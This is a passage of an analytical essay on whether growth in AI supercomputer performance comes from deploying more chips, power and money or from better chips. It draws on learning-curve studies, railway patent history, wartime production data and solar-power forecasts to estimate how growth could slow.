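*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large systems of AI chips. Its trend estimates are based on the 57 that started operating between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest when they did. Performance here means the theoretical maximum number of operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so on a logarithmic scale each accounts for half the growth. The uncertainty ranges are 1.5 to 1.8 for the number of chips and 1.5 to 1.7 for performance per chip, so the share from more chips could be anywhere from about 43 to 59 per cent.

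The trend for the single fastest machine was much less even. Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, led in 2019 with 27,648 chips. By June 2024 the leader was a Meta system with 24,576, and in March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, with 200,000. The growth factors below follow from Pilz and colleagues' performance figures for these machines.

| Period | Total performance | Number of chips | Performance per chip |
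|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to June 2024 | × 7.0 | × 0.9 | × 7.9 |
| June 2024 to March 2025 | × 8.1 | × 8.1 | × 1.0 |
| Whole period | × 57 | × 7.2 | × 7.9 |

Over the whole period, better chips and more chips again each account for almost exactly half of the growth. But all the growth in the first five years came from better chips, while all of it in the last nine months came from buying more chips of the same generation. The railway comparison fits that last jump very well but doesn't fit the earlier growth at all. A forecaster who looked at only one of these periods would have been wrong about the other.

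The starting date also affects the trend in chip numbers. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine from 2013, already had 48,000 AI chips, although it was too slow to rank among the top ten by 2019. Pilz and colleagues think that including machines from before 2019 would probably lower the growth rate of chip numbers. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because companies often keep their systems secret.

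### More chips, more power or more money

"More" can also be measured in power or money rather than chips. If a new chip uses more electricity and costs more than the one it replaces, part of the gain in performance per chip comes from putting more resources into each chip. Pilz and colleagues found that power requirements grew 2.0-fold a year and inflation-adjusted hardware costs 1.9-fold, both faster than the number of chips. These rates imply that power per chip grew by about 25 per cent a year and cost per chip by about 19 per cent.

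| Measure of "more" | Growth per year | Matching measure of "better" | Growth per year | Share of growth from "more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | Performance per chip | 1.6-fold | 50% |
| Power | 2.0-fold | Performance per watt | 1.34-fold | 70% |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | Performance per dollar | 1.3-fold | 70% |

The figure for performance per dollar is 2.5 divided by 1.9. Pilz and colleagues estimated performance per watt separately. Multiplying their estimate by the growth in power gives 2.7 instead of 2.5, so the 70 per cent for power is approximate.

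For the railway argument, the splits by power and money are more useful than the split by chips, because an AI company can run short of power or money, while chips vary in how much of each they require. By those two splits, about 70 per cent of the growth in leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025 was deployment, so premise 3 is mostly right about that growth. The remaining 30 per cent is still exponential growth. If spending had stayed constant and performance per dollar had kept rising 1.3-fold a year, computing power would have doubled every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

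Moravec's linear increases made a large difference at this pace. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus cost $7 billion, 35 times as much. That is 5.1 doublings, which would have taken about 13 years on a constant budget.

Even the growth in performance per chip in these systems may not come from engineering progress alone. Across all AI chips, 16-bit performance improved 1.38-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold in the leading supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this is because supercomputers mostly contain leading chips, but using better chips throughout would make performance higher every year without making it grow faster. Either the best chips improved faster than ordinary ones, which is innovation, or the builders of supercomputers moved closer to the frontier over time, which is deployment. If the builders' choices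 explained all of the difference, they would account for nearly a third of the growth in performance per chip.

### Splitting a training run

The most widely quoted series in AI is training compute, the total number of operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. It has four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the chips achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10 to the power of 15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10 to the power of 25 operations.

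Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, that the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The duration of the largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.4 leaves growth of 3.0-fold a year for the other factors combined. The performance of the leading company-owned supercomputers grew at the same rate when Pilz and colleagues calculated it using each chip's fastest number format.

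On a logarithmic scale, longer training runs account for 23 per cent of the growth in training compute. If the even split between more chips and better chips also holds for company-owned machines, each accounts for about 38 per cent. Longer runs count as deployment because running the same machine for longer requires no better technology. With an even split, more chips and longer runs together put deployment's share of the growth at slightly over 60 per cent.

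Utilisation contributes nothing to this calculation, but only because Pilz and colleagues assumed it stayed at 40 per cent. The assumption probably matters little, since a rise from 30 to 40 per cent over six years would account for about 3 per cent of the growth.

Spending data give a similar split. Pilz and colleagues cite another estimate that the total cost of training a leading model grew 2.4-fold a year. This cost grew faster than the cost of the supercomputers because longer runs use up more of a machine's life and developers spend more on research staff. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year, which implies that spending accounts for about 61 per cent of the growth and compute per dollar for the rest. This split is rough because the two estimates do not cover exactly the same models and years.

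Owning computing power is also different from using it to train one model. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, not counting the experiments that precede a run. A similar gap between capacity and use misled observers of optical fibre, but here the ratio stayed roughly constant, so supercomputer performance and training requirements grew at similar rates.

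### Number formats, double chips and profit margins

Computers can store numbers with more or fewer digits, and shorter numbers take less work to process. AI developers mostly trained models with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, then moved to 16-bit numbers and, more recently, partly to 8-bit ones. If a chart shows 32-bit operations for an old chip and 8-bit operations for a new one, part of the rise comes from counting easier operations.

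The choice of number format can greatly affect comparisons between machines. Microsoft's Eagle is only 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers, but 6.7 times as fast on 8-bit operations. The format has a smaller effect on the trend. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year when measured in 16-bit operations and 3.0-fold when measured in the fastest format each chip supports. The changing format accounts for roughly a tenth of the faster rate.

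Using shorter numbers counts as innovation, because researchers had to find ways to train models with them without spoiling the results. But the gain is limited, since a number cannot have fewer than one bit. A forecaster should therefore treat this gain as a separate factor instead of extending it with the rest of the trend.

The meaning of "chip" can change as well. Manufacturers now join two dies, the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and sell them as one chip. *Neuromorphic engineering* describes a rise from 2,300 transistors on an early microprocessor to 200 billion in a modern graphics processor. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about that many, spread across two dies. Counting per die removes one of the 26 doublings, which hardly matters over half a century. In a six-year series like that of Pilz and colleagues, though, a switch from one die to two would account for about a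 quarter of a 1.6-fold yearly rise in performance per chip. The split by power is less affected, because two dies use roughly twice as much electricity as one.

Measures in dollars have a different weakness because they include the seller's profit margin. Suppose chip makers doubled their prices over six years only because demand was strong. Without that increase, performance per dollar would have risen almost 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, and the share of growth due to spending would drop from 70 per cent to about 57 per cent. Some of what looks like deployment would then be buyers paying more for the same number of chips.

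Nobody outside the companies knows the prices well enough to correct for this. Pilz and colleagues multiplied chip prices by fixed allowances for other equipment and subtracted a uniform 15 per cent discount. They expect the result to be within a factor of three of the true cost 90 per cent of the time. Summit's cost is hard to compare with that of other systems because the laboratory may have paid only about half the usual price for its chips. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.6 in the six years between Summit and Colossus, while the trend across all the leading systems implies a factor of more than five. Even doubling Summit's entire cost to undo the discount would raise the factor only to 3.3.

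## Whether deployment drives innovation

The split between more chips and better chips doesn't show whether the better chips depended on the extra sales. If they did, improvement would slow once sales stopped growing, whether or not chips resemble track.

Deployment could drive innovation in three ways. Manufacturers learn by manufacturing, sales pay for research and factories, and a large market attracts inventors.

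### Learning in production

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane in a given plant falls as the plant builds more of them. The usual form of Wright's law is

c = a x^(-b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, x is cumulative production (all the units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). Wright's aircraft became about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling, so 2^(-b) = 0.8 and b = 0.32. If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 10,800.

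Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, as Basnet and Magee point out, while Moore's law depends on new designs and processes. Evidence from memory chips suggests that this difference matters. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that Irwin and Klenow (1994) found learning carrying over between generations of memory chip in only two of seven cases. Producing a lot of one chip seems mostly to have made that chip cheaper, without helping much with the next. Irwin and Klenow did find that firms learned a good deal from one another's production, even across borders.

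Some gains that look like learning from experience come from investment. As World War II went on, American shipyards needed far fewer hours to build each Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Leonard Rapping attributed this to experience in 1965. According to Lafond and colleagues, Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the improvement came from additional capital.

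A forecast also depends on whose production it counts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a paper on machines that split water to make hydrogen, criticises the standard learning curve for attributing every cost reduction to cumulative deployment. Components may become cheaper for different reasons, and it is often unclear whether experience with one variant of a technology lowers the cost of competing variants. Suppose manufacturers have made 500 machines of each of two variants. If experience with one doesn't help with the other, each variant is one doubling behind where it would be if all 1,000 machines shared a design, and at Wright's rate it costs 25 per cent more. A forecast based on total production would miss this extra cost.

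### Sales that pay for research and factories

Many companies set their research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales. Schmookler (1962) argues in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* that this makes economic sense, because an improvement costs about the same to develop whether the product sells well or badly, but earns more in a larger market.

Suppose an improvement costs $10 million and would win a firm an extra 1 per cent of its industry's sales, with a profit of 20 cents on each dollar. If the industry has sales of $10 billion, the extra profit is $20 million and the project is worthwhile. If the industry has sales of only $2 billion, the extra profit is $4 million and the firm should drop the project, even if its engineers are just as capable.

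Sales revenue is important for chip innovation because Bloom and colleagues estimate that semiconductor research effort had to double about every ten years. If chip makers spend a fixed share of sales on research, their sales must also double about every ten years, after adjusting for researchers' pay. They could spend a larger share instead, but only for so long. A firm that spends 10 per cent of its sales on research can double its effort once or twice without selling more, but would find a third doubling very hard to afford.

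The industry must also pay for factories. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is a rule of thumb that the cost of a leading chip plant doubles about every four years. If a plant costs 5 per cent of the industry's yearly sales and those sales stop growing, a new plant twelve years later will cost 40 per cent of yearly sales.

This need not make transistors more expensive. If a plant makes the same number of chips and the number of transistors on each doubles every two years, the plant's cost per transistor still halves every four years. The difficulty is the upfront cost, which eventually only one or two firms can afford unless the market grows. The trend could therefore end because sales level off, even if engineers know how to build the next plant and its transistors would be cheaper.

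### Railway patents and railway investment

Schmookler's best evidence that inventors respond to demand comes from the railways. He compared American railway patents with railway investment and share prices from the 1830s to the 1950s, smoothing each series to show swings longer than an ordinary business cycle. He measured investment by miles of track added in the early years and by capital spending later.

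| Turning point | Share prices | Investment | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1873 | 1870 | 1875 |
| Trough | 1875 | 1876 | 1877 |
| Peak | 1889 | 1891 | 1892 |
| Trough | 1891–93 | 1897 | 1898 |
| All-time peak | 1908 | 1911 | 1912 |
| Trough | 1920 | 1917–20 | 1921 |
| Peak | 1928 | 1925 | 1928 |
| Trough | 1935 | 1933–34 | 1936 |

The number of patents changed direction after investment did each time, usually one to three years later. Part of this delay arises because Schmookler dated patents by when they were granted, not when they were applied for. The patent office took about a year to grant a patent before the First World War and two years between the wars. Schmookler concludes only that invention and investment moved together.

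Schmookler used a list of about 250 important railway inventions to test whether waves of invention caused the waves of investment by giving companies new equipment to buy. Inventions turned before investment at only three of seven troughs and three of seven peaks, even though he chose the date that put inventions earlier wherever the date of a turning point was doubtful. Railway output and employment generally turned one to seven years before investment did. This suggests that busy railways ordered more equipment, and inventors then worked on what the railways were buying.

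Schmookler could not tell whether inventors were responding to investment itself or to the same prospects of profit that attracted investors. Either would link innovation to deployment, but inventors who follow profit could more easily continue when investment falls, if they see profit in something other than expansion. The link seems weaker for the best inventions, since Mansfield found no significant relationship between investment and the inventions that Schmookler's project rated most important. But Khan and Sokoloff, in *Schemes of Practical Utility*, find that the patents of "great inventors" in early industrial America rose and fell with the economy, as ordinary patents did.

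In the table, railway patents began their long decline in 1912, a year after investment and four years before the network reached its greatest length. Schmookler attributes the decline in all three series to road transport, which gave investors and inventors a more profitable alternative. So invention, at least as measured by patents, did fall along with building in the industry that the railway argument uses as its example.

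Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982) tested whether the pattern held across manufacturing. His team read 15,112 patents issued to 443 large American corporations and identified, where possible, which industries would use each invention. Differences in investment explained 54 per cent of the variation in how many new equipment inventions each industry attracted, compared with 85 to 92 per cent in Schmookler's smaller samples of industries. An industry with twice the investment attracted only about 60 per cent more inventions. Car assembly, car parts and steel invested heavily but attracted far fewer inventions than the general pattern implied.

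Scherer also looked at the industries where inventions originated. Sales alone explained 24 per cent of the variation in their patents. Grouping the industries by type of technology, such as electronics or organic chemicals, raised that to 81 per cent. For each extra dollar of sales, electronics industries produced about eight times as many patents as mostly mechanical ones. Demand matters, but so does how much there is left to invent. Scherer compared industries at one time, though, so his results can't show how quickly invention falls when a single industry stops growing.

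### Why the data rarely settle it

One might hope to measure the effect of deployment by plotting cost against cumulative production. The trouble is that production of most improving technologies has grown roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows at rate g from a starting value x0, then x = x0 exp(gt), and Wright's law becomes

c = a x0^(-b) exp(-bgt)

Cost therefore falls exponentially at rate bg, just as it would if technology improved with time alone. If cost falls 20 per cent per doubling, b is 0.32. In continuous rates, production growth of 40 per cent a year then lowers cost by 0.32 × 40, or about 13 per cent a year, and growth of 10 per cent lowers it by about 3 per cent. Someone who sees cost falling by 13 per cent a year while production grows by 40 per cent can't tell whether cost would still fall by 13 per cent if production grew by only 10 per cent.

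Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tried to decide between the two explanations by comparing their forecasts. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors and solar panels, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They repeatedly fitted each rule to the data up to some year, then compared its forecasts with the actual later costs. In this test, Moore's law means that any technology's cost falls exponentially with time.

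Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, mostly over long periods, but the difference was barely significant. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly ahead. The two rules' cost forecasts nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

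The near-tie is weak evidence about what causes improvement. Devendra Sahal noticed in 1979 that the two rules become equivalent when production grows exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed that this was roughly the case for almost all of their technologies. The Wright forecasts in these tests also used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Separating the rules requires technologies whose production growth changed sharply, and the database had too few.

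Adding a time trend to the equation does not help much either, because cumulative production grows so smoothly. In the American air force's contracts between January 1942 and January 1944, monthly output grew by about 7 per cent a month, with typical fluctuations of 4.7 percentage points, while the growth of cumulative production fluctuated by only 0.6 points. The regression then uses two nearly straight lines, cumulative production and time, to explain a third, and small changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

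Buyers create a further problem because they respond to price. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns against reading learning rates from such data. In his model, cost falls by a per cent a year for reasons unrelated to production, and also falls with cumulative production according to a true learning exponent b. Demand grows by d per cent a year at constant prices, plus ε per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price. (The a here is a yearly rate, not the cost of the first unit.) If one ignores the time trend, the exponent one estimates is

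estimated b = (a + bd)/(aε + d)

Suppose there is no learning, so the true b is zero, but research elsewhere cuts costs by 10 per cent a year. Demand grows by 20 per cent a year at constant prices, and each 1 per cent fall in price adds 1 per cent to sales. Production then grows by 30 per cent a year while costs fall by 10 per cent. The estimated b is 10/30, or 0.33, which implies that costs fall by 21 per cent with each doubling of production. That is almost exactly Wright's figure for aircraft, even though production has no effect on costs in this example.

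The estimate is too high whenever a is positive and b times ε is less than 1. If the true b is 0.32, that is true for any price response below about 3 per cent. Simple learning curves therefore usually exaggerate how much improvement depends on deployment.

Applying Wright's law to chips also requires choosing whether to count chips or transistors. If manufacturers sell the same number of chips every year but double the transistors on each every two years, cumulative production of transistors still doubles about every two years. Wright's law, applied to transistors, would then forecast falling costs indefinitely, even though chip sales were flat. But cumulative transistors is a mixed curve, and in this example all its growth comes from innovation, so using it to explain innovation would be circular.

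### American weapons production, 1940–45

During the Second World War, demand changed for reasons that had little to do with manufacturing costs, a separation that ordinary production data lack. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders later levelled off and fell. The government's criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but the three criteria it issued in March 1942 were about speed and making the best use of factories.

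Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling throughout. If costs had depended only on the current rate of production, they should have risen again when production dropped.

Lafond and colleagues used three datasets to separate the effect of cumulative production from that of a steady trend over time. The first has monthly labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, the second has early and late costs for hundreds of products, and the third has contract prices for branches of the War Department. The percentages per doubling follow from their estimated exponents.

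| Measure of cost | Number of series | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Fall per month from time alone | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 523 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its earlier unpublished version did, that experience and the time trend mattered about equally. Experience appears to matter more in the labour figures, but these may overstate its effect because labour hours also fall when a factory buys more machinery.

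The split between experience and the time trend is uncertain. Nobody recorded how many units manufacturers had made before the war, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate it, and different plausible estimates can raise the time trend's share to about 70 per cent. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, though the margin of error is wide. Lafond and colleagues also discuss Kazuhiro Mishina's detailed study of Boeing's Seattle plant, which found that productivity stopped growing when the plant cut back B-17 bomber production. They did not see this pattern in their data as a whole.

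Each half of the split has more than one cause. "Experience" includes research on a product if the research grew along with its production. "Time" includes anything that helped all products regardless of how many of each a factory had made. Some of that help may have come from the war effort as a whole, including the rapid growth of federal research. So the time trend doesn't depend on a product's own production, but it may still depend on deployment in general. Lafond and colleagues tested for this by adding total war production to the equation and found no consistent effect.

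The study also mostly covers fixed designs. Wartime plants mass-produced aircraft and sent them to separate centres to be fitted with weapons, whose designs kept changing. Studying fixed designs makes the cost comparison cleaner but limits how well the results apply to chips, which improve largely through new designs.

### Improvement before anyone sells the product

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved considerably while nobody was producing them commercially. Since there was no commercial production to learn from, the progress came from research and development, in which developers created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller.

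This rules out the strongest version of the objection, that a technology improves only because factories make more of it. Smaller features are also a large part of Moore's law, so the finding is more relevant to chips than the experience of building aircraft is. But Funk and Magee did not measure how these mechanisms compare with learning in production once sales begin, and they call for more research on this.

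The 13 cases also don't remove the financial link between deployment and innovation. Companies pay for research on products they don't yet sell partly because they expect to sell them, while governments have their own reasons to pay. If investors came to think the market for computing had stopped growing, a laboratory with no sales could lose its budget even sooner than a factory with steady sales.

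### What a halt in growth would do

The wartime figures allow a rough calculation of how much a halt in production growth would slow improvement. Suppose that production has grown by 40 per cent a year for a long time, and that costs have fallen by 13 per cent a year. Yearly output then stops growing but stays at its latest level. With steady exponential growth until then, that level equals g times cumulative production, so after t more years

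x = x0(1 + gt)

With g at 0.40, cumulative production is five times as large after ten years. Had growth continued, it would have been about 55 times as large. The consequences depend on how much of the earlier improvement came from experience:

| Source of the earlier improvement | Improvement rate ten years after the halt | Cost after ten years, as a share of cost at the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 13% a year | 28% |
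| Half time, half experience | 8% a year | 41% |
| Experience alone | 3% a year | 60% |

Even in the last row, improvement doesn't stop, because factories keep producing. They also keep producing after the number of machines in use reaches its ceiling. If a country has 100 million computers and each lasts five years, manufacturers still have to make 20 million replacements a year. Output usually falls somewhat when manufacturers are making only replacements, so improvement would slow more sharply than in the table, but cumulative production would still grow.

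The funding channel could slow improvement more, because it also affects the part attributed to time in the table. The semiconductor estimates imply that holding research effort constant would halve the rate of improvement in about 15 years, even if production experience had no effect. Nobody has measured both channels together for chips, and adding the two slowdowns would probably count some of the same research twice. I think improvement in computing depends substantially on continued growth in production and spending, perhaps for around half its pace, but that estimate of half comes from wartime factories and could easily be wrong for chips.

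A coupling of this size makes premise 3 of the railway argument much easier to defend, but it weakens the conclusion. The premise is now that hardware improves partly because people keep making and buying more of it, rather than that transistor counts grow like railway mileage. The conclusion is now that progress will start to slow when production or spending stops growing, and that the slowdown will take a decade or more to become severe. Defenders of the reply can no longer treat a forecast of saturation as irrelevant to innovation, but they can still point out that railway productivity kept rising for decades after patents and investment had peaked.

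The coupled argument also depends on choosing the right deployment curve. Chips go into phones, cars, data centres and many other products, and money from any of them can pay for the next chip plant. A forecaster therefore has to argue that total spending on chips will stop growing, not just that every household has a computer.

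## Forecasting the end of a deployment trend

Spending on chips must eventually stop growing faster than the economy, because it cannot exceed the world's income. A useful forecast has to give an approximate date for this. Fitting a logistic curve to the growth so far is an unreliable way to estimate the ceiling before the curve's midpoint, because the data up to then contain very little information about it.

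Two hypothetical series show the problem. Series A has a ceiling of 100, an early growth rate of 31.15 per cent a year and a midpoint 14.8 years after the start. Series B has a ceiling of 1,000, an early growth rate of 30 per cent a year and a midpoint 23 years after the start.

| Year | Series A (ceiling 100) | Series B (ceiling 1,000) | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
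| 4 | 3.35 | 3.31 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 59.3 | 108 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 83.5 | 288 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 94.6 | 573 | 6.1 |

Series A and B stay within 1.5 per cent of each other for the first eight years, and few real series are that accurate. By year 8, A has reached 11 per cent of its ceiling and B only 1 per cent. The low ceiling slows A down, but a slightly higher early growth rate makes up for it. By year 12 the gap is 20 per cent, though a forecaster can close part of it by refitting A's growth rate and midpoint to all twelve years.

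In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Modis (1994) measured this uncertainty with about 35,000 fits to simulated data. They found, with 90 per cent confidence, that the error in the ceiling will be less than 20 per cent if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence level as 95 per cent. So a forecaster gets a reasonably good estimate of the ceiling only once growth is half over. The rule also applies only if the series is logistic. Grübler's nine fits to American railways gave widely different ceilings, which shows how much the choice of formula matters.

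The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to Modis, fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later.

### The solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, predicted far too early that solar installations would level off. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that yearly installations would stay close to their latest level. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how each edition raised the starting point to match new data but kept nearly the same flat trend. The 2018 edition's baseline had yearly installations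 falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA's own count for 2025, given in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), is almost seven times as high.

Other counts are higher still. The trade association SolarPower Europe reported 664 GW for 2025 in *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). The IEA's solar research programme first estimated 698 GW, in *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (de l'Epine, 2026), and later about 690 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions hit 690 GW in 2025* (2026). The counts differ partly because some measure the direct current that panels produce and others measure the alternating current that reaches the grid.

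Someone looking only at the curve in 2018 might well have agreed with the IEA. The cumulative totals in de l'Epine imply that the world installed 103 GW in 2017, 109 in 2018 and 114 in 2019, so yearly installations were growing by only 5 or 6 per cent. Over the next six years they grew sixfold. Growth had also paused in 2012, when installations fell from 31 GW to 30.

Falling prices gave Koomey a better reason to doubt the forecast than the shape of the curve did. Solar panels had become 20 to 25 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world had installed 100 GW a year for two decades after 2018, total capacity would have grown from 520 GW to 2,520 GW, or 2.3 doublings, and panels would have become 40 to 48 per cent cheaper. Koomey asked why people would not buy more panels each year at that price. Nordhaus showed that learning rates of this kind often exaggerate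 the effect of production on price, but even half that fall should have attracted some extra buyers.

In the IEA's defence, its baseline described what would happen if governments renewed their existing policies, and governments can always do more. But those policies had already produced rapid growth, and Koomey saw no reason why they should suddenly stop doing so. He suspected that the IEA's model arbitrarily limited how much solar and wind power a grid could take.

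The IEA's more recent forecasts are also fairly flat, though at a much higher level:

| Forecast | Yearly solar installations |
|---|---|
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook 2018*, baseline | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 |
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook 2025* | Average of 540 GW through 2035 |
| SolarPower Europe, June 2026 | 612 GW in 2026, rising to about 864 GW by 2030 |
| IEA, *Renewables 2026* | Average of 600 GW for 2026–31 |

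The 2025 figure comes from pv magazine. The last figure comes from the total of 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW) reported in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026).

This time the IEA may be right, at least for a while. *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (EFE, 2026) reports that the IEA expects installations of all renewables to fall 11 per cent in 2026, to 733 GW. New solar installations in China fell 55 per cent in the first nine months of the year, after the government replaced fixed tariffs with compulsory auctions. The IEA estimates that more than 90 per cent of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money.

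This fall is due more to a change of policy than to a shortage of places for panels, and SolarPower Europe expects growth to resume in 2027. A forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, so a correct forecast for 2026 would be weak evidence that the method works. Even in a year of falling installations, 612 GW of new panels would increase installed capacity by about a fifth.

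### Why solar kept growing when railways stopped

In 2018, solar power had far more of its market left to win than French railways had at the end of the nineteenth century, when they had already won most of theirs. Solar capacity in 2018 was less than a fifth of its 2025 level, and even in 2025 solar supplied just over 8 per cent of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine. Market share does not show where growth will stop, but solar's small share in 2018 did show that it had plenty of room to grow.

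The cost of the next unit also moved in opposite directions. Railway companies had used up the best routes, whereas solar panels came out of factories at lower and lower prices, which made them worthwhile in more and more places. If the price falls by c per cent a year and each 1 per cent fall increases the amount people want by ε per cent, then

growth rate of the ceiling = εc

If prices fall by 10 per cent a year and ε is 2, the ceiling rises by 20 per cent a year. A logistic curve fitted with a constant K will then keep giving too low a ceiling, much as the IEA did.

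Solar has a version of the best-routes problem. Panels in the same region produce most of their power around midday, so power from each new panel is sold into a market the others already supply. SolarPower Europe reports that in more and more countries, congested grids, negative prices and curtailment (grid operators switching panels off) are holding back installations. De l'Epine estimates that solar could meet about 31 per cent of electricity demand in Spain in 2026 but only about 9 per cent in the United States. Spain is therefore probably much closer to its ceiling, at least until batteries and new power lines raise that ceiling.

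### Electricity, chips and waiting times

As with solar panels, each dollar spent on AI hardware buys more every year, about 1.3 times as much computing power, which makes new uses affordable. Data centres also resemble railways, in that the sites with spare electricity and a quick grid connection are presumably built on first.

In their study of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues extended the trends for the leading system to 2030:

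| Requirement of the leading system | March 2025 | Growth per year | 2030, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6-fold | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9-fold | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 2.0-fold | 9 GW |

They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, given how fast chip production had grown and how much companies had promised to invest. They were more doubtful about the nine gigawatts of power, which is roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

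The difficulty is getting that much electricity to one place. Running at full power all year, the 2030 system would use 79 terawatt-hours, while solar generation alone grew by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025. The electricity use of all data centres grew by 17 per cent that year, according to pv magazine, while total demand grew by nearly 3 per cent. If data centres use 2 per cent of the world's electricity, they would take about 13 years to reach 10 per cent at those growth rates. AI data centres are growing faster than data centres in general, so it could happen much sooner, but a worldwide shortage of electricity is still unlikely to be the first limit.

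National grids could come under strain much sooner. Data centres accounted for half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). If the amount they add each year doubled annually and the growth from everything else stayed the same, total demand would be growing 4.5 times as fast after three years. Utilities would have to build power stations and lines fast enough to keep up. Companies can avoid the power limit at any one site by spreading a training run over several, as Pilz and colleagues point out, but if the sites are all in the same country this doesn't reduce the total demand on its grid.

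Waiting times limit the speed of growth rather than the final level. If capacity grows by a factor of G each year and a data centre takes L years to build and connect, then

capacity under construction = (G^L - 1) × capacity in operation

A company that doubles its capacity every year and waits two years for each site needs three times its present capacity under construction. If the wait lengthens to three years and the company keeps the same ratio of construction to capacity, its capacity grows by 59 per cent a year instead of 100. Growth has slowed but not reached a ceiling, though the chart may look as if it has. Long queues need not stop growth. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) lists grid connection delays among the renewable energy industry's problems in 2025, a year in which renewable installations rose by 16 per cent.

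Chip and memory plants also limit how much the industry can add each year. An AI chip needs fast memory next to it, so the scarcer of the two determines how many complete chips manufacturers can ship. Memory may well run short first if new chips carry more of it than old ones. For example, if the number of chips grows 1.6-fold a year and each new chip has 1.3 times as much memory, memory makers have to expand their output 2.1-fold a year. When they cannot, prices rise and some buyers wait, but the shortage also gives manufacturers a reason to build more plants. If chip shipments hardly grew for a year because memory was short, that would therefore be poor evidence of a lasting ceiling, much like solar's slowdown in 2018.

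### Ord's argument for a slowdown from 2027

Growth could also end because buyers stop wanting so much more computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a possible reason in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays on AI. He discusses compute scaling, the strategy of using more chips to make AI systems more useful. Developers can use the chips for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text; for reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks whose answers a computer can check; or for inference, letting the finished model work longer on each question.

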